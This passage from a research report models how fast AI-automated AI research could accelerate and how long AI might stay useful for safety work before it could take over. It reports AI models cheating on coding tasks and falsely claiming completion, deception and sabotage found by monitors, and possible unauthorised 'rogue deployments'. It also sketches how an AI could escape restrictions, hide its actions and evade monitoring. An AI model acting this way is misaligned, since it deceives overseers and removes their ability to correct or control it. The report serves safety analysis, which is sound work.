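A must have a ceiling, because no software could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate this ceiling in two parts, using the human brain as a reference point. A brain may perform about 10^15 calculations a second, or 10^24 over 30 years of learning. They guess that training the first AI to automate research will take about 10^28 calculations. By these estimates, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as the AI's training, though they allow for anything from a hundred to a million times.

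The second part is how far learning could improve beyond the brain's.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able than others | 3 to 10 times |
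| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Only the first row comes from a detailed calculation. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 pieces of training data for each adjustable number in a model. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. If the rule applied to brains, a model could match a brain using about 30,000 times less training compute, but nobody knows whether it does. Davidson asked people with relevant expertise to guess the less transparent entries.

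Together, the gains multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10^10 because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. With the first part included, software could become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at tenfold a year.

Gains this large have no precedent in AI. The 700-fold saving since GPT-2 is far smaller, but it is an imperfect guide because it measures how much less compute developers need to reach an old level of capability. The relevant question here is how far they can raise capability with a fixed amount of compute, and there may be more room for that.

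### Why the curve bends

As A approaches its ceiling, r falls linearly from its starting value, r₀, to zero. Acceleration ends when r reaches 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the ceiling. That fraction is one sixth if r₀ is 1.2, and 72% if r₀ is 3.6, the highest value in the range (own arithmetic).

The table shows a single run with an initial speed-up of 8, r at 1.2, p at 0.3 and the limit 11 years of progress away. Each year of progress here equals eight doublings of A (own arithmetic).

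| Year of progress | Months it takes | r at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.7 | 1.09 |
| Second | 2.3 | 0.98 |
| Third | 2.3 | 0.87 |
| Fourth | 2.9 | 0.76 |
| Fifth | 4.8 | 0.65 |
| Sixth | about 11 | 0.55 |

The curve has the S shape described earlier, but progress accelerates only slightly, peaking at a third faster than at the start. The first twelve months still contain more than four years of progress, mainly because research starts out eight times as fast and takes a while to slow down.

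The straight-line decline is an assumption. Returns could fall much sooner if further gains needed huge experiments, or they could hold up until A was within a factor of ten of the limit.

### The results and two variants

Davidson and Houlden ran two variants alongside the main model.

| Outcome | Main model | With retraining | With a gradual build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 56% | 57% | 59% |
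| At least 10 years within 1 year | 17% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

The retraining variant, which adds the extra doubling of A that shorter training runs require, hardly changes the results. The delay from retraining slows acceleration, but it also slows the later decline, because the company can lengthen its training runs again. The estimates of the initial speed-up already include training time.

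The gradual variant starts with AI that adds only 10% to the pace of software progress and builds up to full automation over five years. It makes extreme outcomes more likely because Davidson and Houlden also raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limit about three years further away. They had lowered r in the main model to allow for progress before full automation, which the gradual variant simulates directly. Davidson has said that with unchanged parameters the gradual version gives a slower explosion, as one would expect, since earlier AI should use up the easy discoveries.

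The feedback loop has surprisingly little effect on the one-year results. If software progress stayed at its initial speed for the whole year, three years of progress would require an initial speed-up of at least 6, which has a probability of 60%, and ten years would require at least 20, which has a probability of 17% (own arithmetic). The simulated results are almost identical, because the runs in which progress accelerates roughly balance those in which it fades. The loop matters more over shorter periods. At constant speed, the chance of three years of progress within four months would be 21% instead of the simulated 41%, and ten years would be impossible.

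Davidson and Houlden do not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI. They place their forecast between those of sceptics, who doubt an explosion would continue past a tenfold gain in efficiency, and writers who expect it to finish in days or weeks. By their rough estimate, the model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*.

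Chan and colleagues reach a similar speed using a different method. They assume no initial speed-up and no shortage of compute or data, and average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. But Jones limits λ to at most 1. With the same r but a λ of 0.3, about the value Davidson and Houlden use for p, the tenfold acceleration takes about six years (own arithmetic).

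### Is the model more precise than the evidence?

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that its equations, simulations and probabilities make the forecast look far better supported than it is. The reader asked why, if better teaching material could improve learning by up to 300 times, it could not do so by 3,000 or three million. The reader added that about half the evidence on the initial speed-up came from guesses by five AI company employees. People who saw only the headline figures would probably overestimate how much anyone knows.

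Davidson replied that the model is only four lines long, and that most of the paper goes into estimating the inputs from as many angles as possible. Giving a range for each input lets readers see where a forecast comes from and substitute their own numbers. According to the paper, nobody should trust its exact figures. But Davidson agreed that the limits to software are much more uncertain than the simulation assumes, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He also removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as a forecast of how big the explosion would be.

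He then tested a wider range, raising the largest possible gain beyond human learning from 10^10 to 10^16. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years hardly changed. The criticism of the limits is therefore serious for the extreme forecasts but much less so for the 60% figure, which depends mainly on the initial speed-up. The evidence for that speed-up is also mostly guesswork.

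Assuming σ = 1 may be a bigger problem. If σ were 0.5 with equal weights, the ceiling on research effort would keep the initial speed-up below the assumed range. Davidson also concedes that the model ignores where AI researchers would get new data, a weakness he sees in most work on the subject.

### A large speed-up without an explosion

Automation could speed up progress considerably even if r is below 1. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* credits this point to Greenblatt and estimates the effect assuming that compute keeps growing at a constant rate.

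Each doubling of AI labour produces r doublings of A, which provide r more doublings of labour, and so on. If r is below 1, the series 1 + r + r² + … adds up to 1/(1 − r), and feedback multiplies the growth rate of A by this amount. The growth rate doubles at r = 0.5 and triples at r = 2/3, then stays at that higher level. Larger training runs would also make each AI researcher more capable. With this effect included, Davidson roughly estimates that software would improve three to five times as fast as before, and AI as a whole two to three times as fast.

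Greenblatt also put his own guesses into Davidson and Houlden's model, counting only the speed-up over the AI systems of eight months earlier. He gets about two and a half years of progress in the first year. He cautions that compute may be growing more slowly by the time AI can do all the research, which would lower the pace of progress that automation multiplies.

The opposing argument is that AI systems may think quickly but learn slowly. Today's language models acquire their deeper skills in training, so a model is limited to those skills until its successor is ready. Much research requires people to master one new idea before they can reach the next. If AI could do that only by training a new model each time, it might take over every research task and still make discoveries no faster than people do. Progress would accelerate sharply only after people or AI systems found a way for models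 to learn much faster.

Greenblatt doubts that such systems would really have automated AI research, since finding new methods of learning is part of that research. The systems might do 98% of the work and leave the hardest part undone. Davidson and Houlden's forecast does not cover this case, because their scenario begins only when AI is as useful as 30 fast-thinking copies of every researcher.

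## Is there a period when AI is very useful but not yet dangerous on its own?

Automated research could bring dangerous AI sooner, but the same AI could help people make AI safe. How much it can help depends on which of two capability levels AI reaches first. At the usefulness level, AI greatly speeds up research, including safety research. At the takeover level, AI could take control from people despite the safeguards in place. The useful period is the time when the most capable AI is above the usefulness level but below the takeover level. If AI reaches the takeover level first, there is no useful period.

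The growth models predict how quickly AI passes through a range of capability, but not the levels at which it becomes very useful or dangerous on its own. The case for expecting it to become very useful first therefore rests on arguments about what research and takeover each require, with very little data so far.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the range between the two levels a "sweet spot" in his essay *AI for AI safety* (2025). He describes a capability loop, in which AI helps make AI more capable, and a safety loop, in which AI that people can already use safely helps them make the next systems safe, measure their risks, and hold back development when necessary. If the capability loop can use vast amounts of AI labour while safety work has to wait for people, Carlsmith expects people to lose control of AI unless they restrain its development for a long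 time.

He has a broad range of safety work in mind. AI could research alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It could fix security flaws in software, so that an escaped AI system could break into fewer computers. It could also help governments negotiate limits on AI and check that others comply. Each use may become practical at a different level of capability, so each may have its own sweet spot.

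Carlsmith aims for this range mainly because people may be able to delay AI progress for only a limited time. If they pause before the usefulness level, they have to do most of the safety work themselves, and if they pause after the takeover level, they are working with systems that could already take control. If AI in this range made safety research five times as fast, a six-month pause there would allow as much research as two and a half years of unaided work (own arithmetic).

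He is not sure that the total amount of delay is fixed. An early pause could make later ones easier by giving companies and governments practice at coordinating. People have good reason to doubt a developer that promises to race ahead and then stop at the last safe moment. The sweet spot is also more dangerous than any earlier stage, because AI may be only slightly below the level at which it could take over and may be able to drive rapid further progress.

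Carlsmith also doubts that people will get to benefit from a sweet spot. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or it might pass through the sweet spot too quickly. People might also fail to get useful safety work out of capable systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to think competition would make this worse. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have only half as long to use AI at each capability level for safety research before a more capable system replaces it. Competitors also have reason to put most of their people and AI systems to work on capabilities.

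### Safeguards move the takeover level

The takeover level depends on the safeguards as well as the AI. An AI system might be able to take control if it could copy itself to outside computers without its developer noticing, but not if the developer restricted its access and monitored it. Better computer security elsewhere would also raise the level.

AI can widen the range in which it is safe to use by helping people build safeguards. If AI is three doublings of A below the takeover level, and each doubling helps people raise that level by half a doubling, AI reaches it after six doublings. If each doubling raised the level by a full doubling, AI would never reach it (own arithmetic).

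Safeguards may not keep up with AI progress for long. Forethought warns that guardrails suited to one level of AI could quickly become inadequate during a software intelligence explosion. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that laws and institutions, in particular, may not respond any faster when AI progress accelerates. Carlsmith expects that restricting what AI can do will eventually not be enough. Above the takeover level, in what he calls the "spicy zone", AI could still help with safety, but people would rely on it to choose not to take control.

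Treating the takeover level as a single line is a simplification. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that capability has many dimensions, and that AI companies differ in what they can safely handle, so everyone's safety depends on more than the most careful company. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a model without a sharp boundary, in which danger rises with capability and safety knowledge lowers it at every later level of capability. In this model, pausing capability research makes later AI less dangerous if safety research continues.

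AI can also do serious harm before it is capable of taking over. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes incidents in which AI agents took irreversible harmful actions that their users had not anticipated, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge or permission. This is evidence that agents can act without authorisation well before they can take control, but not that any of these agents could have kept control against organised opposition.

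### Why usefulness might come first

Taking control would require many abilities at once. An AI system would have to escape its developer's restrictions, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection, and defeat the people who tried to stop it. It could speed up research with far fewer abilities, for instance by writing faster code or finding flaws in experiments. If narrow research skills improve faster than broad ones, AI could become very useful while it is still far from able to take control.

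The Singapore Consensus similarly argues that autonomy, generality and intelligence are most dangerous in combination. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and highly intelligent at driving, but it would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because it could do little else. The example shows why great skill at one task need not be dangerous, though it is an imperfect comparison for research, which is much broader than driving.

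Some AI safety plans rely on this difference. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes a plan to build an expert AI researcher, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy more general AI. The plan is attractive because AI research is only a small part of what people can do, but the essay concludes that an AI scientist will not solve alignment.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives another reason to expect AI to be very useful before it is dangerous on its own. He thinks an AI capable of taking control could probably also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself, presumably when it built more capable successors. If he is right, the ability to help arrives no later than the ability to take over. But the two could arrive almost together, and the argument does not cover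 an AI that could take control through, say, exceptional hacking skill without being a good researcher.

There is some evidence that AI can already do useful safety work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog that AI agents had developed training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and left the model's capabilities intact. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and held up in a separate test with longer conversations. However, the agents were working on failures that benchmarks could measure, and much of safety research has no such benchmarks.

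### Why danger might come first

AI would be most useful for research if people could give it a large project and leave it alone for weeks. To finish the project, it would have to make long-term plans, get around obstacles, manage its resources and recover from mistakes. An AI system acting against its developers would need the same abilities. The gap between research skills and takeover skills could therefore close just as AI became very useful.

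People could supervise the work more closely, but that would slow it down. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy in 2024, describes this tradeoff in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The leading AI companies all plan to use AI more and more in their safety work, and if they don't check everything it does, they may give it the power to take over.

If AI finishes a 100-day research project in one day but people need ten days to check the results, the project takes 11 days, which is about nine times as fast rather than 100 times (own arithmetic). Thorough checking raises the takeover level, but it can also raise the usefulness level, because the same AI now speeds up research by less. A safeguard widens the useful range only if it raises the takeover level by more than it raises the usefulness level.

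An AI system that did alignment research well would spend much of its time studying how AI systems come to have the wrong goals, so it would probably notice any conflict between its own goals and those of its developers. Critics of the sweet spot conclude that an AI able to solve alignment would also be able to see reasons not to solve it.

This conclusion doesn't rule out all useful help. People might get good work from an AI system with the wrong goals if they monitored it closely enough. Systems slightly better than human experts might also be much easier to align than vastly superhuman ones, and once aligned, they could help work on the next generation. The disagreement is largely about what kind of problem alignment is. If it consists of many smaller problems, AI of moderate ability could make a great deal of progress. If it requires a few discoveries beyond the best human researchers,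 the first AI able to make them may already be capable enough to take over.

### Is safety research harder to check?

Even if AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, it may be able to automate capability research well before it can automate safety research. Carlsmith calls this "uneven capability arrival". The capability loop would then be running at full strength while the safety loop had barely started, and AI could pass through much of the range where it is useful but not yet dangerous before it helped much with safety.

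Capability research has an advantage because its results are easier to test. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of training AI to make money. A developer could score the AI on imaginary trades, then on real trades, and finally on how much it raised the value of a company. Each test is riskier and more informative than the one before, but a developer could survive several failures and learn from them.

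Alignment research may have no such series of tests. The most direct test would be to deploy a superhuman AI system and see whether it tried to take control, but people might not be able to learn from a failure. Researchers can instead test weaker systems or put stronger ones in artificial situations, but they then have to judge what the results imply about a more capable system in the real world.

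In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could get these judgements badly wrong without intending to deceive. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe. If developers train AI to satisfy human reviewers, its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some may also be mistakes that no human colleague would make. For example, an AI agent might name a file after the bad behaviour it is testing for, which would reveal the test's purpose to the AI taking it.

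Another problem arises when people combine the evidence. Suppose three tests each fail to detect a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they always fail together because they share a false assumption, all three miss it 10% of the time, so treating them as independent understates that risk by a factor of 100 (own arithmetic). Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to share more errors than human researchers do, because many of the AIs will be copies of the same model or have similar training.

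They also cite figures from AI developers that show why checking matters. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These rates do not apply to ordinary research, where honest success is usually possible. People could detect the false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they would not have that advantage when judging a new theory of alignment.

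Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of checking. He worries most about conceptual research, such as comparing approaches that nobody can test yet, where people often disagree for a long time, as they do in philosophy. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. Capability research needs reliable checking too, because AI also cheats on its coding tasks. This gives companies a commercial reason to work on the problem, but Carlsmith cautions that their solutions could still come too late in an intelligence explosion.

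### When would the danger be greatest?

The amount developers must spend on safety to avoid disaster is sometimes called the safety tax. One argument is that this tax is low for AI about as capable as people, highest for mildly to moderately superhuman AI, and lower again for strongly superhuman AI.

AI about as capable as people would have few ways to gain lasting power. To start its own leading AI laboratory, it would have to obtain enormous computing power and keep a large organisation secret. To steer an existing company's research from the inside, it would have to keep deceiving people who were looking for such behaviour and controlled the hardware it ran on. It could still cause harm, but probably less than a complete takeover would.

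Mildly or moderately superhuman AI might overcome these obstacles before anyone had a good general theory of alignment. Capability research could also get furthest ahead of safety research during this period. Before then, people limit how quickly any field can be automated, which keeps progress in different fields more even. Mildly or moderately superhuman AI may transform fields whose results are easy to measure and do much less for others. Strongly superhuman AI could probably work well in every field, so progress in each would depend more on how much computing power people gave that field.

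By that stage, earlier AI systems may have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment. People would also know more about which designs were dangerous, which could make it easier to agree to pay for safer ones.

The claim that danger rises is better supported than the claim that it later falls. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Dario Amodei saying that problems seem especially likely when AI goes from being less powerful than people to more powerful, because it can then do far more, including hiding its actions. The later fall depends on people getting safely through the most dangerous stage, alignment methods continuing to work if the design of AI changes, and developers using enough of the earlier AI labour for safety rather than capabilities.

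If the argument is right, the useful period comes just before the safety tax reaches its peak. AI could then do alignment research and help companies and governments negotiate and enforce agreements to spend more on safety. Those agreements would have to be in force before the most dangerous systems arrived.

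## How long would that period last?

The growth models can turn the gap between the usefulness level and the takeover level into a length of time, once somebody has decided where the two levels are. Let A₁ be algorithmic efficiency when AI reaches the usefulness level and A₂ its value when AI reaches the takeover level. If A rises at a rate of f(A), the integral that Ord uses to date a singularity gives the length of the period when it stops at A₂:

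T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₁ to A₂

The growth model gives only f, and nobody has measured A₁ or A₂. Writing the levels as values of A also assumes that AI gets from one to the other by becoming more efficient. That assumption is doubtful if taking control requires abilities that efficiency alone doesn't bring.

### Five doublings or ten

When AI does all the research under Jones's law, each doubling of A takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before, so we can find the length of the period by adding up the doubling times. If A doubles every six months without feedback, an initial threefold speed-up shortens the first doubling to two months. The table shows our calculations of the period's length in months, assuming β is 0.5.

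| Gap between the levels | Initial speed-up | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings | No feedback | 30 | 30 |
| 5 doublings | 3 times | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| 5 doublings | 10 times | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 doublings | No feedback | 60 | 60 |
| 10 doublings | 3 times | 27.9 | 14.9 |
| 10 doublings | 10 times | 8.4 | 4.5 |

Over five doublings, raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 shortens the period by about a quarter, while raising the initial speed-up from three to ten shortens it by 70%. Over ten doublings, the same increase in r shortens the period by almost half.

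The width of the gap matters as much as the speed-up. With a threefold speed-up and r at 1.2, a gap of two doublings lasts just under four months and a gap of ten lasts fifteen months. The evidence on the initial speed-up is mostly guesswork, and the evidence on the width of the gap is even weaker. The early doublings may also take longer than the table shows, because it assumes that AI already does all the research at the usefulness level, when people may still be doing some of it.

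### What a fast crossing costs

A company that crosses the gap in 2.6 months instead of 30 loses more than nine tenths of the time. It may not lose any AI labour. With λ = 1, Jones's law is dA/dt = δLA^(1−β), which rearranges to

L dt = A^(β−1) dA/δ

The left side is the AI labour spent during a short interval. Adding it up between the two levels gives

total AI labour = (A₂^β − A₁^β)/(βδ)

Neither time nor compute appears on the right-hand side (own derivation). A company with twice as many chips has twice as many AI researchers and crosses the gap in half the time, so the total labour is the same. With β = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much labour as the last, and five doublings together take 11.2 times as much as the first.

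If λ is below 1, a fast crossing uses more AI labour in total than a slow one. At λ = 0.5, crossing in a tenth of the time takes a hundred times the workforce, and so ten times the total labour. The extra labour goes into duplicated work.

How much AI labour safety research gets depends on how a company divides that labour between safety and capabilities. If half always goes to safety, safety research gets as much labour as capability research needs to get through the whole period. If a tenth goes to safety, safety research gets a ninth of that amount.

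A fast crossing leaves less time for human work. A hundred people reviewing the AI's work put in 250 person-years over 30 months but only 22 over 2.6 months (own arithmetic). A fixed stock of chips also runs less than a tenth as many experiments, unless each experiment needs less compute. Work that must be done in sequence is affected most, because a three-month training run can't finish in 2.6 months. A fast crossing would therefore do little harm to safety research that consists mainly of thinking, but would greatly harm research that depends on people checking results or waiting for them.

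### Published estimates

In an interview recorded in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra assumed a default of about 12 months between the automation of AI research and superintelligence that people could not control. The 80,000 Hours episode description gives the time as "perhaps a year or less". She reasoned that automation could compress the progress people would otherwise expect over 10, 20 or 30 years into a year or two, or even six months. She was not certain of the figure, and at one point also mentioned windows of two and six years.

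Her reasoning implies an average speed-up of 5 to 60 times, by this report's arithmetic. Davidson and Houlden gave only about a 20% chance that better software alone would compress ten years of progress into one. A one-year default is therefore fast by their standards, unless uncontrollable AI is less than ten years of ordinary progress away when automation arrives, or growing hardware adds to the pace.

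AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* uses a method closer to the integral above. For each gap between two milestones, such as an AI that matches the best human researcher and one that vastly exceeds it, it estimates how long people would need to cross the gap by themselves. It combines this with an estimate of how much AI speeds up research at each end. If people would need ten years, and the speed-up rises from 5 times to 50 times by the same percentage with each step of progress, the crossing takes a little over nine months (own arithmetic). Most of that time passes early, while the speed-up is still small, so the starting speed-up affects the total more than the final one.

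This method avoids estimating r, but it requires a guess at how long people would take to build something far more capable than themselves. In the *AI 2027* story, an AI system that is not working against its developers is replaced after four to six months by one that is. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, calculates that this change takes about 2.8 doublings of AI labour.

The same forecasters now expect AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated. Largely for this reason, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model did. If the weaker feedback continues into the useful period, the first doublings will be slower, but a later start does not by itself make the period longer.

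METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests a slower course. Its model extends current trends in compute and algorithms, using eight parameters instead of the AI Futures model's 33. In the median run, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most runs, AI efficiency increases by a factor of between a thousand and ten million by 2035. The model has no takeover level, so it doesn't estimate how long the useful period lasts. But if AI becomes very useful before late 2032 and reaches the takeover level only around 2035, the period lasts more than two years.

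These estimates start and stop at different points, and none uses exactly the two levels that define the useful period. The three-year median in Davidson's earlier model for Open Philanthropy, for instance, starts when AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, which may be well before it greatly speeds up research. Superintelligence is also a late end point, because AI might be able to take control long before it is better than people at everything.

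### A model without a fixed takeover level

EleutherAI's model of AI governability, published in 2026, replaces the takeover level with a gradual contest between two pools of the AI labour that builds future AI. Uncooperative labour is behaviour that a later, more mature audit would flag and that tends to recur in successor systems. Cooperative labour is the rest. The division is by task, so an AI that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its work to the uncooperative pool.

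Let N be total AI labour (EleutherAI calls it A) and n its natural logarithm. The uncooperative share, q, changes as AI labour grows:

dq/dn = θ(F_u/F − q)

F_u = (1 − φ)[ℓ(1 − q + H) + κq]

F is all the new AI labour that people and the two pools produce, and F_u is the uncooperative part. In the first equation, the workforce's uncooperative share moves towards the uncooperative share of new production.

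| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% at the start |
| H | Human labour relative to AI labour | 5 at the start, halving with each doubling of AI labour |
| ℓ | Leakage: the share of cooperative and human work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI | 6.2% |
| κ | How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, relative to cooperative labour | 1 |
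| φ | Share of uncooperative behaviour that developers have found and fixed | 28% at the start |
| θ | How quickly new systems replace old ones | 1.75 |

The share of misbehaviour that has been fixed, φ, changes as the two sides compete. People and cooperative AI build monitoring tools that let developers first document a kind of misbehaviour and then fix it. The model also includes a stock of evasion, which counteracts these tools. Part of that stock builds up unintentionally, because larger and more automated systems are harder to observe, and uncooperative AI adds the rest deliberately.

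EleutherAI bases some of these values on data. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 1.6–4.8% of its models' work, and Google DeepMind found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, though far less when the scenarios were more realistic. EleutherAI chose an observed rate of 2.5% and guessed that developers see half of what happens, which gives the 5%. Scores in five of Anthropic's model reports imply that a known kind of misbehaviour halves about every four months. EleutherAI set leakage to the value that would keep today's share roughly steady. There is hardly any evidence for the value of κ or for the assumption that uncooperative AI is twice as effective at evasion as cooperative AI is at monitoring.

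With these values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. We can check this by following 100 units of AI labour once human labour has become negligible. The 75 cooperative units produce 4.7 uncooperative units through leakage, and the 25 uncooperative units produce another 25, for a total of 29.7. Evasion has grown by then, so fixes catch only about 19% of these, which leaves 24 uncooperative units. Some of the work that fixes catch goes to waste, so total production is about 96 units, and 24 out of 96 is again 25% (own arithmetic from EleutherAI's equations).

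EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. AI labour equals human labour after 2.3 doublings, or about a year if it doubles every five months. The uncooperative share crosses 10% when AI labour is ten times human labour. If the useful period runs from the first point to the second, it lasts 3.3 doublings, or about 1.4 years at the same rate. Nothing sudden happens at either point, and EleutherAI argues that people should not expect one decisive handover of control.

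Other plausible parameter values give very different lengths. EleutherAI ran the model many times with values drawn from wide ranges, and 35% of the runs never reached 10%. Among the runs that ended above 20%, a quarter passed that level within five months of AI labour equalling human labour, and another quarter took more than three years.

Small changes to the central case also alter where it ends.

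| Single change to the central case | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Leakage below 3% | Under 10% |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces less than 0.7 times as well as cooperative labour | Under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Under 10% |
| Fixes come six times as fast | Under 10%, but never much below 8% |
| Fixes come more slowly than in the central case | Full takeover |
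| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | About 1.5% |

The last row is the most important, because the calibration counts all of today's misbehaviour as self-reproducing when very little of it is. EleutherAI expects this to change as AI does more of the work. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI's plain-language summary, calls that change the most important thing to understand. Until somebody measures it, the 25% figure illustrates how the contest works and should not count as a forecast.

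Anthropic's reports show that newer audits find more misbehaviour in the same older AI models, which gives some support to one of the model's predictions. This is a weak test of the model, since almost anyone who expected audits to improve would have predicted the same result.

### Why speed drops out, and when it comes back

The speed of AI progress doesn't change where EleutherAI's model ends up. Every term grows in step with AI labour, so fast and slow takeoffs pass through the same shares on different dates. This resembles the result for AI labour above and has the same weakness, which is that some safety work depends on calendar time.

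Slower progress could decide the outcome or make no difference to it, depending on how much of safety work AI can speed up. EleutherAI calculates the fix rate by dividing the five months AI labour takes to double by the four months a known misbehaviour takes to halve, and assumes that fixing speeds up along with everything else. If halving a misbehaviour always took four months instead, and AI labour doubled every two and a half months, the fix rate would be half the central value, which leads to full takeover. If AI labour doubled every 30 months, the rate would be six times the central value, enough to keep the uncooperative share under 10% (own arithmetic).

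### Stronger safeguards

Safeguards lengthen the period by raising A₂. In the example with a threefold speed-up and r = 1.2, raising A₂ by one more doubling adds 1.4 months to the 8.7-month period, or 16%. The same doubling adds 50% to the research effort needed for the crossing, because later doublings take more work (own arithmetic). When progress is accelerating, better safeguards therefore add a lot of AI labour but little time for people. At r = 0.8, the extra doubling adds 2.8 months.

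Some safeguards have to start long before the period does. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra gives the example of stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, which takes a long time and which AI may still be bad at when it first becomes dangerous. Monitoring can also give warning. Of EleutherAI's runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today when AI labour reached five times human labour, 79% ended well, compared with 22% of those in which it was higher. But every good run had a bad one that looked almost the same, so seeing little misbehaviour would not prove that the period still had time left.

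### Earlier use on safety

Using AI for safety sooner lowers A₁, which extends the period at its start, when progress is slowest. In the same example, starting one doubling earlier adds at least 2.1 months, and up to six if feedback has hardly begun (own arithmetic). Cotra suggests doing this by using AI that is good at AI research to improve the skills AI needs for safety work, such as biological defence or careful reasoning about ethics, which companies would otherwise develop late.

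A company can also slow the crossing by moving AI labour from capabilities to safety. If it moves half, with λ = 0.6 and nothing else changed, the 8.7 months become about 13 (own arithmetic). Cotra thinks the companies' safety plans are most likely to fail at this step. She says a company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign 100 to safety, because its competitors would overtake it if it assigned more. None of the leading companies has committed to a particular share. An agreement between them to spend half their compute on safety could break competition law, and a government that required it would have to decide what counts as safety research.

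### Slower development

Slowing development reduces f(A) at every level between A₁ and A₂. Ord mentions restrictions that governments or companies could adopt, including monthly speed limits on capability and compulsory pauses at set levels. A limit of one doubling every six months would bring the five-doubling example back to 30 months, regardless of r and the initial speed-up.

Cotra would stretch a one-year transition to ten or twenty years. She prefers slow, continuous progress to a long pause followed by a jump, and thinks it may be worth going slightly further if the additional capability is mainly useful for defence. Carlsmith points out that holding AI back would also limit safety researchers to less capable systems.

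The most detailed pacing proposal of 2026 is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the team behind *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, described it in an interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion and to check each other's compliance, which the team considers feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres. AI research becomes public. In the mid-2030s, development pauses once AI outperforms the top human experts, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved.

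Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably be too short because capable systems could hide their failures and developers may have to stop several times and redo training runs. Both reasons concern calendar time. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people could solve the problem, but he still allows a few years. His team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and he gives about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does.

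Chips would also accumulate during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, developers could resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much compute. In Jones's law, the growth rate is proportional to C^λ, so with λ = 0.6 the 8.7-month crossing would shrink to about two months with ten times the compute, and to about 17 days with a hundred times (own arithmetic). Plan A therefore calls for destroying data centres built after the agreement if the agreement breaks down.

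## Which parameters change the predictions most?

An input can determine whether progress accelerates and still have little effect on how soon AI reaches the next level of capability. Modelers test how sensitive a prediction is by changing one input while holding the others fixed, drawing all the inputs at random many times, or replacing the equations.

### Changing one input at a time

Davidson and Houlden's model of fully automated research has only four inputs, so it is simple to test by changing one at a time. The table shows how long progress takes when one input moves between two values and the others stay at an initial speed-up of 8, an r of 1.2, a p of 0.3 (λ multiplied by labour's share of research) and a limit 11 years of progress away (own arithmetic). Davidson and Houlden spread their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the table uses the middle half of their range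 for the initial speed-up (4 to 16) and for r (about 0.7 to 2.1). They give no clear range for p, so the table halves and doubles it. For the distance to the limit, the table uses their whole range.

| Input | Months for 5 doublings of A | Months for 24 doublings (three years of progress) |
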